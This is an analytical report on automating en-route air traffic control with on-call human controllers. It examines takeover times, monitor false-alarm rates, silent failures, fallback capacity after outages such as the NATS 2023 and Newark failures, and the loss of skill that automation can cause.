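Experiments on failing automation have mostly tested people who were already watching the traffic, as the students in Thackray and Touchstone's 1989 experiment were. In another simulation, with eight retired controllers, heavier traffic made the controllers significantly worse at detecting conflicts only when they had no automated help with routine tasks. But they were slowest to detect conflicts when they had that help and the fewest aircraft. Quick reactions may therefore be hard to count on in an automated sector during quiet hours.

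In a simulation where automation detected and resolved conflicts, participants who were better at finding conflicts by hand intervened faster and more accurately when it failed. Much of the variation between people had other causes, so a provider can't rely on selecting controllers for this skill. The result also suggests that takeovers will become slower if controllers lose the skill through lack of practice.

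Keeping people mentally involved may help too. In an experiment at Delft University of Technology, eight participants monitored a fully automated system, which then failed. Their workload rose less sharply after the failure when they had answered broad questions about the traffic beforehand, but they did not necessarily control the traffic more safely or efficiently.

Mercer, Gomez and colleagues ran a larger simulation at NASA in 2012. Over two weeks, controllers staffed five neighbouring high-altitude sectors under four ways of dividing the work between people and software, from nearly current practice to nearly full automation. They were at their own sectors throughout. A separate experiment came closer to a cold start by using a display that hid all traffic until the software detected a conflict, then showed every aircraft and highlighted the two involved. But the controller was already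 at the right screen with nothing else to do. In a realistic test of on-demand supervision, the controller would be busy with another task and would be called without warning.

Such a test should report the slow takeovers as well as the average. Suppose half of all takeovers take less than 90 seconds and one in twenty takes more than three minutes. These values are invented, and they assume a log-normal distribution, in which a few takeovers last much longer than most. After allowing 75 seconds for the pilots and the descent, the share that would succeed depends on the warning:

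| Warning before loss of separation | Time left for the takeover | Takeovers completed in time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 45 seconds | 5% |
| 2 min 45 s | 90 seconds | 50% |
| 4 min 15 s | 3 minutes | 95% |
| 5 min 15 s | 4 minutes | 99% |
| 6 min 45 s | 5 min 30 s | 99.9% |

A warning only as long as the typical takeover would therefore be too short half the time. Achieving the value of 0.99 used earlier for recovery after a call (r1) would take almost twice that warning. It would also require every timely instruction to be correct, which is optimistic given the hurried mistake at Überlingen.

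Takeover times from studies of automated driving are no basis for setting how much warning a controller gets. Drivers in simulators often take over within a few seconds, but in many studies the timing ends when the driver first brakes or steers, which she can do before she fully understands the situation. She is also responsible for only one vehicle, is already at its controls, can see the road by looking up, and can slow down and stop. An air traffic controller has to understand the movements of many aircraft, none of which can stop, and can act only through their pilots.

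### Stepping in early or late

An earlier call would give the controller more time, but there would be less evidence of trouble. Dekker and Woods examined this dilemma with a pilot, a dispatcher and four controllers who averaged almost 14 years of experience. The participants planned their response to a radio failure in a future system. In the scenario, an aircraft had just reported starting a climb when its radio and height reporting failed near two crossing streams of traffic. Nobody knew its height or whether it would fly on to its home base or land at a nearer airport.

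One controller proposed taking direct control of every incoming aircraft and keeping them 5 miles apart. Another objected that this would be "a mad scramble". They considered asking every crew to announce its manoeuvres, but that would have overloaded the controller with messages. Taking control of only the leading aircraft would have mixed two kinds of control in the same airspace. A general warning would have given the incoming crews little information, since nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do. Eventually, one controller asked whether they had to do anything.

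Dekker and Woods concluded that controllers could not decide when to intervene without also deciding how many aircraft to take over and how much control to take from each. A controller who intervened early had to take over many aircraft, because it was unclear which ones would be affected, while one who intervened late had time to instruct only a few. Experience may not teach controllers when to intervene, because a controller who steps in early and sees nothing happen never learns whether she needed to. If she then intervenes late and has a close call, she may go back to acting early.

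The participants worked from static pictures without a time limit, so the exercise shows why the decision is difficult but not how long it takes. In the imagined system, pilots were largely responsible for their own separation, which made it harder to justify taking control from them. Ground-based automation that already instructs every aircraft would remove some of this difficulty, but the controller would still have to decide whether the automation was handling the traffic adequately.

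An alarm doesn't remove the dilemma, because someone has to decide when it should go off. An early alarm may alert the controller to problems that the automation would have solved, while a late one may come when few good solutions remain. Dekker and Woods also objected that such an alarm creates a system with only two states, in which either the machine or the human does everything.

### Does a longer warning solve the problem?

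Some designs predict conflicts much further ahead than a short-term alert does, up to 20 minutes for Erzberger's main program and up to an hour for Project Bluebird's Mallard. That far ahead, small errors in the estimated wind or speed can lead the system to predict a conflict between aircraft that would pass safely, or to miss a real one.

As an illustration, suppose that the typical error in the predicted gap between two cruising aircraft (its standard deviation) is a quarter of a mile for every minute of prediction. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that the aircraft will really pass less than 5 miles apart is:

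| Time ahead | Predicted gap of 2 miles | Predicted gap of 8 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 64% | 27% |
| 10 minutes | 88% | 12% |
| 5 minutes | 99% | 1% |
| 2 minutes | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |

Twenty minutes ahead, more than a third of calls about the 2-mile pair would be unnecessary, while ignoring the 8-mile pair would miss a conflict more than a quarter of the time. Five minutes ahead, it is nearly certain whether each pair will conflict, and almost four minutes remain for the takeover. A long enough warning therefore makes the dilemma much less severe for two aircraft in level flight, because a call five to ten minutes ahead could be based on good evidence and still leave time to act.

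Climbs and descents are harder to predict. Over five minutes, BluebirdDT's average error for descending Boeing 737s would add up to more than 2,800 feet. The automation would have to either call a human about many pairs of aircraft that were not in conflict, or wait and leave less time for the takeover. Storms add uncertainty because pilots may ask to leave their planned routes.

Early detection does not guarantee an early call to the controller. The automation may find a conflict 20 minutes ahead with ten possible solutions, then lose them one by one as other aircraft move and storms grow. If it calls only when the last solution disappears, the controller may have two minutes left. A fair comparison between designs should therefore use the time from the call to the loss of separation, not the prediction range. It is a separate question whether the system can recognise its limits early enough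 without making too many false calls.

Dekker and Woods proposed that the machine should continuously report how hard it is working to keep the situation under control, and let the supervisor ask why. A fall in the number of available solutions would be one sign that it is working harder. This suits continuous monitoring better than on-demand supervision, because someone has to follow the reports. A two-stage call could be a compromise. At the first notice, the controller would finish or hand over her other work and start studying the sector, and at the second she would take control. But frequent first notices would leave her less time for other work.

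The automation can also gain time by making the traffic safer before it calls the controller, as Mallard does when it moves both aircraft to unoccupied altitudes. This gives the controller more time to understand the situation, provided that both pilots comply and the altitudes stay free. It works only if the automation detects the conflict while it can still communicate with the aircraft. In a silent failure, the controller gains time only if the automation's earlier clearances were fail-safe.

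## Can the system tell when it needs a human?

Early warnings and fail-safe clearances give an on-call controller more time, but she can use it only if she gets a call. Under on-demand supervision, the call comes from the automation or from a monitor, a program that runs alongside the automation and keeps checking whether it can still handle the traffic. In the earlier risk formula, d is the share of difficult situations in which she gets the call.

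### What can trigger a call

The simplest trigger is a check on the operational design domain. Engineers turn the declared conditions into limits on things the system can measure, such as the number of aircraft, the wind and the distance to the nearest storm. The monitor calls a human when any of these nears its limit. Such checks are easy to test, but they miss any condition that nobody thought to list, and they can miss a dangerous combination of conditions that are each within limits. *AutoODD* (2025) describes an automated search for such combinations. One test case was AirTrack, a program that detects other aircraft in camera images, because models of this kind may fail only when particular weather, light and background coincide. In en-route control, the combination might be a strong wind and an unusual number of climbing aircraft, if the developers had tested the software with each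 but never with both.

A monitor can also use the model's confidence. One method is to run several separately trained models on the same traffic and treat wide disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. For example, the automation continues if five models predict that an aircraft will reach 35,000 feet in four to five minutes, but calls a human if their predictions range from four to nine. *Safety Enhancement for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Separation Assurance* (2021) proposed a related safeguard, a safety module for a learned controller of an en-route sector. But *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that estimate their own uncertainty, warns that a model can be confident and wrong when inputs are unlike its training data. Models trained on the same records can also make the same mistake. All five may predict a normal climb for an aircraft with engine trouble, because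 the records contain hardly any such flights.

Other monitors check directly for unfamiliar inputs, which is known as out-of-distribution detection. They measure how much the current traffic differs from the traffic in the training data, and call a human when the difference is too great. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates the limits of this method with a program that reads traffic signs for a car sold in Europe. A Chinese sign is outside the program's design domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the program may have had too few pictures to learn from. The program may also have failed to learn a third sign because of how its developers set up the training. A detector has a good chance of flagging the first two signs, but it may miss the third, which can look just like the training data.

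Traffic control is also difficult because the automation's own instructions affect the situations it faces next. *Uncertainty-Aware World Model for Aerial Image-Goal Navigation* (2026), which is about drones, points out that the usual detectors look for changes in static inputs and ignore how later observations depend on the agent's actions. An automated controller might send one aircraft after another around the same side of a storm until the last has no room to turn, even though each radar picture along the way could look ordinary.

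The monitor can also call a human when the main program and an independent checker give different results. Erzberger's TSAFE, for example, might predict a conflict between two aircraft that the main program classifies as safe. The monitor can call without determining which program is right, but this trigger misses any case in which both programs make the same mistake.

The last trigger is a forecast that the traffic will become too complex, based on the number of aircraft, crossing tracks, climbs and descents expected in the sector. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's roadmap relies on this trigger but gives no measure of complexity. A forecast could give the longest warning of these triggers, since traffic builds up over many minutes. It would not help on a quiet night like the one at Überlingen, when the controller had three aircraft to handle.

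A designer can combine all five triggers so that the system calls a human when any one of them fires. The system then misses fewer situations that need a human but makes more unnecessary calls. If each trigger fires needlessly in 1% of hours, independently of the others, the combination does so in almost 5%.

### Why most calls can be false

A monitor can make two kinds of error. A miss is a failure to call a human who is needed, or a call that comes too late to be useful. A false call brings in a human who is not needed. Most monitors compute a score and call a human when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false calls.

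Suppose that help is needed in one of every 1,000 sector-hours, and that the monitor calls a human in 99% of those hours and in 1% of the others. Over 100,000 sector-hours, help is needed in 100, and the monitor calls a human in 99 of them. It also calls a human in 999 of the 99,900 hours that need no help. Only 99 of its 1,098 calls, or about 9%, are therefore necessary. Most calls are false alarms, even though the monitor is accurate, because hours that need no help are far more common than hours that do.

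The next table shows what happens when the designer moves this monitor's threshold. It assumes that the scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both kinds of hour. All the values are invented.

| False calls, as a share of hours that need no help | Real needs caught | Misses per 100,000 sector-hours | False calls per 100,000 sector-hours | Share of calls that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
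| 5% | 99.9% | 0.1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 99% | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 94% | 6 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 82% | 18 | 10 | 89% |

For ten sectors open day and night, the 1% setting produces two to three calls a day, but a human is really needed for only about one call every four days. It misses about one real need a year. The 0.1% setting produces a call every two days, and about half of the calls are real, but it misses about five real needs a year. No setting gives both few misses and mostly real calls. That would take a monitor that better distinguishes the hours when a human is needed from the hours when one isn't.

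Common scores for such detectors don't show this problem. One of them, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen case of trouble scores higher than a randomly chosen normal case. The monitor in the table would have an AUROC of 0.9995 out of 1, although fewer than one in ten of its calls are real at the 1% setting. *Epistemic Deep Learning* recommends also reporting the AUPRC when unfamiliar inputs are rare. This measure accounts for how many alarms are true.

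Tests of a tool that American controllers use show the same effect. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis et al., 2012) analysed the FAA's Conflict Probe, which predicts losses of separation up to 20 minutes ahead. Controllers resolve most conflicts early, so real traffic contains few to test the probe on. FAA engineers had therefore shifted recorded flights in time to create enough conflicts, and run the altered traffic through a simulation. In about 11,000 encounters from the Chicago centre, the probe with improved settings detected 98.9% of conflicts and gave false alarms for 5.3% of the aircraft pairs that did not conflict. Only 24.5% of its alerts were valid, compared with 12% under the old settings.

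Those rates imply that fewer than 2% of the pairs were in conflict. In ordinary traffic, without conflicts added by the engineers, the valid share could be even lower. The improved settings also excluded flights that were well off their routes from the analysis. That makes sense for judging a planning tool, but a controller on call may need to hear about an aircraft that has strayed from its route.

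The probe's overall accuracy depends on what counts as a correct answer. In the best test on Washington traffic, it was right about 96% of aircraft pairs when the count included pairs it correctly ignored. The best score without credit for those pairs was 19%. The test set included aircraft almost 25 miles apart horizontally and 4,000 feet apart vertically, which few controllers would worry about. Buyers therefore need to know how many easy cases are included in a claim that a monitor is 96% accurate.

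### What controllers do with unreliable alerts

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, found that a reliable conflict aid improved controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. When the aid was inaccurate, controllers detected a particular conflict better without it. The traffic was the same either way, so they probably searched less carefully when they had the aid. On-demand supervision encourages this much more strongly, because controllers are supposed to be free to do something else unless the system calls them.

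Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. In a simulated control task, 96 participants failed to detect the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms. A controller can check a false alarm when the system calls her, but nothing prompts her to look for a miss.

False alarms may also do harm if controllers learn to ignore alerts. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for this "cry wolf" effect in radar data from five facilities. They examined the tracks around 497 conflict alerts to see whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed course or height, and how soon. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert went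 off.

This is good evidence because it comes from real work, although five facilities are few for such a comparison. It is also reassuring about the present system. But the early responses show why it may not apply to a controller on call. The controllers in the study were following the traffic, so they could judge an alert at a glance and often did not need it. A controller on call has to learn what the traffic is doing before she can tell whether an alert is false. Each false call takes her away from other work, and she may start by assuming that the next one is false too.

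Alert systems in service can also be much worse than the 47% in that study. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of en-route conflict alerts in American facilities were unnecessary. They based this on how long alerts lasted and how often and when controllers responded, so the figure probably includes true alerts about conflicts that a controller was already resolving. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that a West African upper-airspace system gave 315 short-term conflict alerts over 11 months, and that experts judged 313 of them, almost one a day, to be false. The paper warns that controllers may disregard alerts in such a system, especially if several kinds of alarm make the same sound.

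People may respond less to alerts when they have other work to do. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task that stood in for flying while a display alerted them to nearby traffic. When more of the alerts were false, the students complied with them less and did better at the tracking. They seem to have shifted attention from the alerts to the tracking, which was certain to need it. A controller handling another sector has the same incentive.

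It is unclear how reliable an alert has to be. Rein and colleagues pooled 12 experiments and estimated that automation helps people once it is right about 65% of the time, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 72%. Only one of the experiments was about air traffic control. The experiments also tested aids for people who were already doing the task, so the result cannot serve as a standard for a monitor that has to call in a human.

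When a provider sets the threshold for calling a controller, it has to consider missed problems as well as how many false calls controllers will tolerate. Raising the threshold until calls are rare and mostly real means the system misses more problems, and under on-demand supervision no controller is watching to catch them. If the provider keeps the threshold low, it has to make false calls quick to assess, for example by immediately showing which aircraft and which trigger caused each one. It also has to measure whether controllers respond more slowly as false calls accumulate.

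A threshold that varies with conditions would help. If one storm hour in 20 needs a human, 84% of the monitor's calls during storms would be correct, compared with 9% on average, assuming that it works as well in bad weather. A provider could set a lower threshold in storms, when most calls are correct, and a higher one in quiet hours. However, a rare failure on a calm night would then be more likely to go undetected.

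The two-stage call described earlier faces the same limit. When the FAA worked on showing the Conflict Probe on the controller's main radar display, it found that red alerts alone, which mark a predicted loss of separation, would probably help controllers. Adding yellow alerts for less certain cases might give controllers too much information, although they wanted some information about near-conflicts. An early notice to a controller on call would be a kind of yellow alert, useful only if the system sent few such notices.

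Counting false calls in live operation is hard, because once a controller has turned an aircraft, nobody can know whether the automation would have resolved the situation. Rein and colleagues note that some of the probe's false alarms may concern situations that could develop into a conflict and that a controller would want to know about. A provider that counted these alarms as errors and tuned the monitor to remove them could make it less safe.

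### Silent failures

The hardest silent failure to detect occurs when the automation and its monitor share wrong data. Suppose every program is working correctly, but an aircraft's instruments report 35,000 feet when it is really at 36,000. The automation sends another aircraft across its path at 36,000 feet. The two are now at the same height, but the radar shows them 1,000 feet apart, as they should be. A separate conflict checker gets the same answer because it uses the same reported height. The aircraft's collision avoidance system also relies on reported heights, so it may calculate a safe gap too.

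Missing data can have the same effect. In 2006, two aircraft collided over Brazil after one stopped broadcasting its position and nobody noticed in time. A single transponder failure can reduce what controllers know about an aircraft and also hide it from other aircraft's collision avoidance systems, so the airborne safety net is not always independent of the systems on the ground.

Drift is a change too slow to trigger an alarm. Suppose that a trajectory predictor's error in climb rate grows by 10 feet a minute every month, as airlines change their aircraft and procedures. After two years, the error is 240 feet a minute, or 1,200 feet over a five-minute climb, which is more than the vertical separation minimum. A monitor that compares each month with the previous one detects a change of only 10 feet a minute and never triggers an alert. Comparing each month with the original tests would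 reveal the trend, if someone had set a limit for it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking wants operators to track performance over the short and long term and to look for early signs of such degradation. This is work for engineers between shifts, because a controller who takes over during one shift can't correct a drift that developed over two years.

A plan can also be wrong even when the data are right. In the earlier example, a heavy airliner climbs through another flight's level at 1,000 feet a minute instead of the expected 2,000. The weather is calm, the aircraft type is common and the sector has few flights. The model's confidence is high because similar aircraft have nearly always climbed faster. A checker that uses the same performance figures does not detect the error.

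A monitor can detect the mistake from the aircraft's later movement. After 30 seconds, the aircraft is 500 feet lower than planned. A call at this point leaves about five minutes before the aircraft lose separation, enough for most of the takeovers considered earlier. But a 500-foot limit would cause many false calls, because a flight would exceed it within a minute if errors were as large as BluebirdDT's average for descending Boeing 737s. A 2,000-foot limit would cause far fewer, but the monitor would not call for two minutes, leaving about three and a half. That is less than the 4 minutes 15 seconds needed to cover 95% of takeovers in the earlier example.

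### What an independent monitor adds

A monitor built by a separate team using different methods can catch errors in the automation developers' code and assumptions. How much it adds depends on which errors remain. Suppose the automation's own triggers catch 95% of the situations that need a human, and the monitor catches 90% of the rest. Together they catch 99.5%. But if half of the situations the automation missed came from wrong data that the monitor also uses, the monitor catches none of those and still catches 90% of the others. The total then falls to about 97.3%, and 5.5 times as many situations go undetected.

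Half may be an overestimate. The second monitor handles only situations that the first set of triggers has missed, and wrong data are a common cause of those misses. Testing it only with random software faults would therefore overstate its value. Engineers should also feed it false heights, frozen radar tracks and outdated wind data, and count how often it still calls a human.

The same limit would apply to any automated oversight system that a regulator accepted in place of a human monitor. The two American conflict tools show how hard it is to avoid shared inputs. Conflict Alert, the short-range warning, predicts an aircraft's path from its current speed and heading. Conflict Probe also uses the flight plan and the cleared route, but it starts from the same speed and heading.

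Making a monitor more independent usually makes it less accurate. If it ignores flight plans, errors in the plans cannot affect it, but it will give a false warning whenever an aircraft is about to level off below another. Using the plans avoids those warnings but exposes the monitor to errors in the plans. TSAFE checks both the present motion and the planned route, which catches more conflicts but also produces more alarms about turns and climbs that will never happen. Because a human is rarely needed, even a small increase in the false-call rate greatly reduces the share of calls that are real.

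A second source of data is the better remedy where one exists. Radar measures an aircraft's position, and many aircraft also broadcast a position from satellite navigation. A monitor that compares the two can detect a fault in either. Height errors are harder to detect because both sources usually report the reading from the aircraft's own altimeter.

Much of the recent research on monitors for machine learning concerns images, and most of it has little to do with traffic pictures of this kind. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), for example, applies such monitors to landing an aircraft by camera. A camera monitor can judge whether a runway image is blurred or strange, but a monitor for a traffic sector also has to judge how dozens of flights will affect one another. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous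 Systems* similarly calls for detection to cover interactions between agents and the wider environment as well as the raw data. Lanzi and colleagues also treat an AI system's behaviour on data unlike its training data as an open research problem for aviation. There are therefore no known figures from a working en-route system to compare with the 95% and 99% detection rates used in these examples.

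The easiest failure to detect is a complete stop. The automation can send a short signal every few seconds, and a separate device can call a controller when the signal stops. This works even if the automation has crashed and can't make the call itself. It doesn't detect a program that keeps running but gives bad instructions. A call about a complete stop is also the most demanding kind for a controller, because it concerns every aircraft in the sector at once.

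## What if the controller must take back the whole sector?

If the automation stops completely, whether a controller can cope depends on fallback capacity, the amount of traffic that people can handle safely without it. If the sector holds more traffic than that, they will not have time for every aircraft, even if they take over quickly and correctly.

Edwards and Lee, in *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, reviewed research on such failures at NASA's Ames centre and described how a provider could create this problem. Automation reduces the controller's workload, and the provider uses the spare capacity to admit more flights, often with smaller margins between them. The extra flights are safe only while the automation works. If emergency plans still rely on the controller to keep the traffic safe after a failure, she will have to manage traffic that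 she could not have managed without automation even before the failure.

Engineers call such a system brittle. A system that degrades gracefully loses some capacity in a failure but keeps working. In air traffic control, this means that aircraft must stay safely separated while traffic falls to a level the weakened system can handle. Reducing traffic takes time because aircraft cannot stop in midair.

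### Thirty aircraft and room for fifteen

Suppose an automated sector holds 30 aircraft. Each takes 15 minutes to cross it, so two enter and two leave every minute. One controller can manage 15 aircraft. If the automation fails and the neighbouring sectors immediately stop sending traffic, the number of aircraft falls by two a minute and reaches 15 after 7.5 minutes.

The overload is worst at the start, when the controller knows least about the traffic. If she needs three minutes to take over, nobody separates the aircraft meanwhile, and 24 are still in the sector when she gives her first instruction. The inflow will probably not stop at once, because the neighbours have to turn or hold flights already close to the boundary. If aircraft keep entering at the usual rate for three minutes, the overload lasts 10.5 minutes.

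Normal traffic cannot resume after the controller takes back the sector. A sector limited to 15 aircraft can accept only one a minute, half the usual flow. In a two-hour outage, other sectors and airports would have to hold, reroute or ground almost 130 of the 240 flights due to enter.

Neighbouring sectors may well run the same software and fail at the same time. Suppose this happens to four sectors in a row along a busy route, each with 30 aircraft, and entry to the first stops immediately. The first sector empties into the second, so traffic in the second doesn't start to fall until the first is clear.

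| Sector along the route | Time until it holds 15 aircraft |
|---|---|
| First | 7.5 minutes |
| Second | 22.5 minutes |
| Third | 37.5 minutes |
| Fourth | 52.5 minutes |

Four controllers would together be responsible for 120 aircraft but could manage only 60. They could hold flights in the first sector to shorten the overload in later sectors, but this would keep the first sector full for longer.

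### The NATS failure of August 2023

Real failures on this scale have so far involved conventional systems. On 28 August 2023, NATS lost the computer system that passes flight plans to British controllers. That system was not responsible for keeping aircraft apart, and controllers kept their radar and radios throughout. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), commissioned by the Civil Aviation Authority, the British regulator, reconstructs the day.

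At 08:32, the system received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The plan included the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The software mixed up the two locations and calculated that the flight would leave British airspace before entering it. The system shut down to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The backup ran the same software, received the same plan and shut down too. Both had stopped within about 20 seconds.

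Staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, while the system processed 700 to 800 in a typical busy hour. Four hours of stored data kept the service running at first, but the stored plans became less accurate as flights changed, and NATS had to restrict traffic.

| Local time | Flights allowed into UK airspace per hour |
|---|---|
| 11:00 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 30 |
| 15:24 | NATS begins to ease the limits |
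| 18:03 | No limits |

Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, almost six hours after the failure. The disruption affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million. NATS received no reports of safety incidents directly caused by the failure.

The fallback was therefore safe but had very little capacity, and it was safe largely because NATS had almost two and a half hours between the failure and the first limits on traffic. Those limits delayed departures, so they could not reduce the number of aircraft already in the air. Those aircraft would be the immediate problem if automated separation failed.

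NATS told the panel that it would need about 200 more staff, at £10.75 million a year, to process 80% of the usual volume of flight plans by hand, and that the manual entry would cause more mistakes. The panel agreed that neither safety nor cost justified the extra staff. A full human fallback for separating aircraft would probably be too expensive as well, because that work takes longer to learn than entering flight plans.

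NATS later discovered that a 2018 version of the software would have set the faulty plan aside for a person and continued with the others. When the supplier rewrote the software in 2021, it left out the check that did this, which NATS had not known about. The system had processed more than 15 million plans without encountering this combination of conditions, so its record did not show that it had become more brittle.

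### The Newark outages of 2025

Controllers in Philadelphia direct aircraft in and out of Newark airport, near New York. In 2025 their radar data came from New York over telecommunications lines. On 28 April the main line failed, and the backup "did not kick in like it was designed to do", an FAA official told senators (Bloomberg, *Newark Backup Data Line Failed Before 90-Second Radar Outage*, 2025). The controllers had no radar or radio for 90 seconds.

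In its statements on Newark, the FAA (2025) reported that controllers lost their radar displays and communications again at about 3:55 a.m. on 9 May, also for about 90 seconds. On 19 May, they lost their radio frequencies for about two seconds.

An aircraft flying at 250 knots covers about 6 nautical miles in 90 seconds. During that time, the controllers could neither see it nor speak to it. Automation that relied on the same lines could not have tracked or contacted it either, and calling a human would not have helped. When a failure disables both the automation and the controller's tools, fallback capacity drops to zero, and the aircraft depend on the instructions they already have, their crews and their onboard collision avoidance systems.

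The outages also left fewer people available. On 28 April, the FAA said it had fixed the equipment but was now short of staff, and some controllers later took time off to recover from the stress. In June, the area that handles Newark had 24 certified controllers against a target of 38, according to the FAA's *Operating Limitations at Newark Liberty International Airport, Order Establishing Targeted Scheduling Limits* (2025).

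That order limited the airport to 56 arrivals and departures an hour during runway construction and 68 at other times, down from a previous limit of 77. The FAA cited construction and staffing as well as the equipment outages, so the outages alone do not explain the whole reduction. The FAA (2025) later raised the limit to 72 and extended it to October 2026.

The same facility failed again on 21 September 2026, this time for hours. A switch on the main line broke, and the FAA then found that railway workers had cut the backup line (Funk, 2026, *Air traffic control calamity disrupting hundreds of US flights*). The FAA had moved the link to two separate fibre routes the year before (AVweb, *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic*). So many flights diverted to Boston, hundreds of miles from the facility, that the airport ran out of spare capacity and stopped accepting flights for a time.

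### Ways to degrade gracefully

Gariel and Feron (2008) observed in *Graceful Degradation of Air Traffic Operations* that air traffic systems have often developed by trial and error, with safety improvements made after an accident or a near miss. They wanted designers to show in advance that a new system stays safe when parts of it fail. Several measures could help an on-demand design stay safe through such failures, but each reduces the capacity gains or staffing savings that made the design attractive.

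The most dependable is a cap on traffic tied to fallback capacity. Edwards and Lee include such limits among their remedies. In the example sector, where a flight takes 15 minutes to cross, a cap of N aircraft leads to an overload of 15 × (1 − 15/N) minutes:

| Most aircraft allowed | Gain over manual control | Overload after a complete failure |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | None | None |
| 20 | 33% | 3 min 45 s |
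| 25 | 67% | 6 min |
| 30 | 100% | 7 min 30 s |

A provider would have to set the cap at the number of aircraft a controller can manage when she has just been called, which may be fewer than 15. If she can manage only 10 at first, a sector capped at 15 can be overloaded for five minutes. The cap should also be lower when storms are near, because each aircraft then needs more attention.

The automation can also issue conflict-free paths in advance. If every aircraft always has instructions that keep it clear of the others for the next ten minutes, most of them can fly through a 7.5-minute overload without new instructions. Edwards and Lee describe a simpler version in which aircraft follow one another in standard streams at a set distance and stay separated with very little input. A Georgia Tech thesis, *Toward a graceful degradation of air traffic management systems*, proposes increasing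 the distance between aircraft when communications, navigation or surveillance fail.

Wider spacing reduces capacity. At 480 knots, increasing the distance between aircraft from 8 miles to 12 cuts a stream from 60 flights an hour to 40. Flights may also have to take longer routes. A path that is clear of conflicts when the automation issues it may not stay clear if a storm moves across it or a heavy aircraft climbs more slowly than expected.

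Stopping the inflow works only if neighbouring sectors have room. In the example, they would have to absorb 15 aircraft in 7.5 minutes. If they also rely on automation to run at twice the manual limit, they have to leave some of that capacity unused every day in case another sector fails.

If the automation in a sector fails, spare controllers could split the sector. Two could manage 30 aircraft if each had a working position, a radio frequency and enough knowledge of the area. But ten such sectors hold 300 aircraft, and if the automation failed in all ten, they would need 20 controllers within minutes. Five controllers on call could cover only 75 aircraft, while keeping all 20 on site would remove the saving in staff.

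Controllers from elsewhere cannot quickly fill in, because they have to qualify for each position. The FAA moved 12 controllers from Long Island to Philadelphia in 2024 when it transferred the Newark traffic. The FAA had no comprehensive staffing strategy for the move, according to a federal audit described by Brodsky (2026) in *Transportation Department watchdog cites failures in Long Island air traffic controller transfers*.

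A simpler backup, such as Erzberger's TSAFE, could keep aircraft apart while the sector empties. It needs different software from the main system, and preferably its own data. NATS had given its two flight-plan systems separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but one flight plan stopped both because they ran the same software. NATS does run a second, different program in its most critical systems, such as radar and radio, but says the cost of developing and assuring one limits this elsewhere. If the backup can handle only 20 aircraft, a provider that relies on it has to cap the sector at 20.

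These measures work better together. With a cap of 20 aircraft and ten minutes of conflict-free paths, the overload in the example would end in less than four minutes, leaving time for a slow takeover while the paths are still valid. The sector would carry a third more traffic than under manual control, a much smaller gain than the doubling that the automation alone seemed to offer.

### Bainbridge's argument

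Controllers sometimes have to improvise. In 2007, a truck hit a pole carrying telephone lines and cut off communications at the Memphis centre, with about 200 aircraft in its airspace. Edwards and Lee report that the centre had no local emergency procedure and that the controllers kept the service going with their own mobile phones. They had been working that traffic themselves until the lines failed.

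The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why later generations may be less able to do this. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they don't know how to automate, which tend to be the hardest. The operator usually has to take over when something has already gone wrong, so she needs more skill than in ordinary work. But she gains and keeps that skill by doing the work often and seeing the results, and automation has taken away this practice.

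Bainbridge added that the problem can go unnoticed for years, because the first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand and still have the skills that their successors never learned. Her last irony was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in training.

With the values invented earlier for on-demand supervision, the automation meets a situation it cannot handle once in 1,000 sector-hours, so a controller who covers one sector for 800 hours a year deals with one about every 15 months. If better automation made these situations ten times rarer, she would deal with one every 12 or 13 years. Covering several sectors would give her more practice, but in traffic that she knows less well.

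NATS faced a similar problem with its engineers. On the day of the failure, a specialist was on call at home and reached the site 3 hours and 15 minutes after the system stopped. NATS calculated that having such a specialist on site at all times would take 102 more staff. It also doubted that the extra staff could stay expert, because its specialists learn mainly from project work and these staff would mostly be waiting for faults.

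Bainbridge's argument does not show how quickly skill fades, or that automation makes a system less safe overall. Flying has become much safer while cockpits have become more automated. Suppose lack of practice lowers r1, the chance of recovery after a call in the earlier risk formula, from 0.99 to 0.9. If better automation also makes difficult situations ten times rarer, the risk still falls, from 3.45 to 1.2 per million sector-hours. If it only halves their number, the risk rises to 6 per million. Skill loss therefore matters most when automation is good enough to take away practice but not yet good enough to make calls very rare.

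### How quickly skills fade

Few studies have measured how controllers' skills change when automation does their work, so most of the evidence comes from studies of other skills. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 results on skills that people had learned and then stopped using. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores are normally distributed, this puts the average person below about 92% of people who have just finished training. Performance fell more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Many of these people had only recently learned the skill when they stopped using it, so a controller with ten years' experience would probably lose less.

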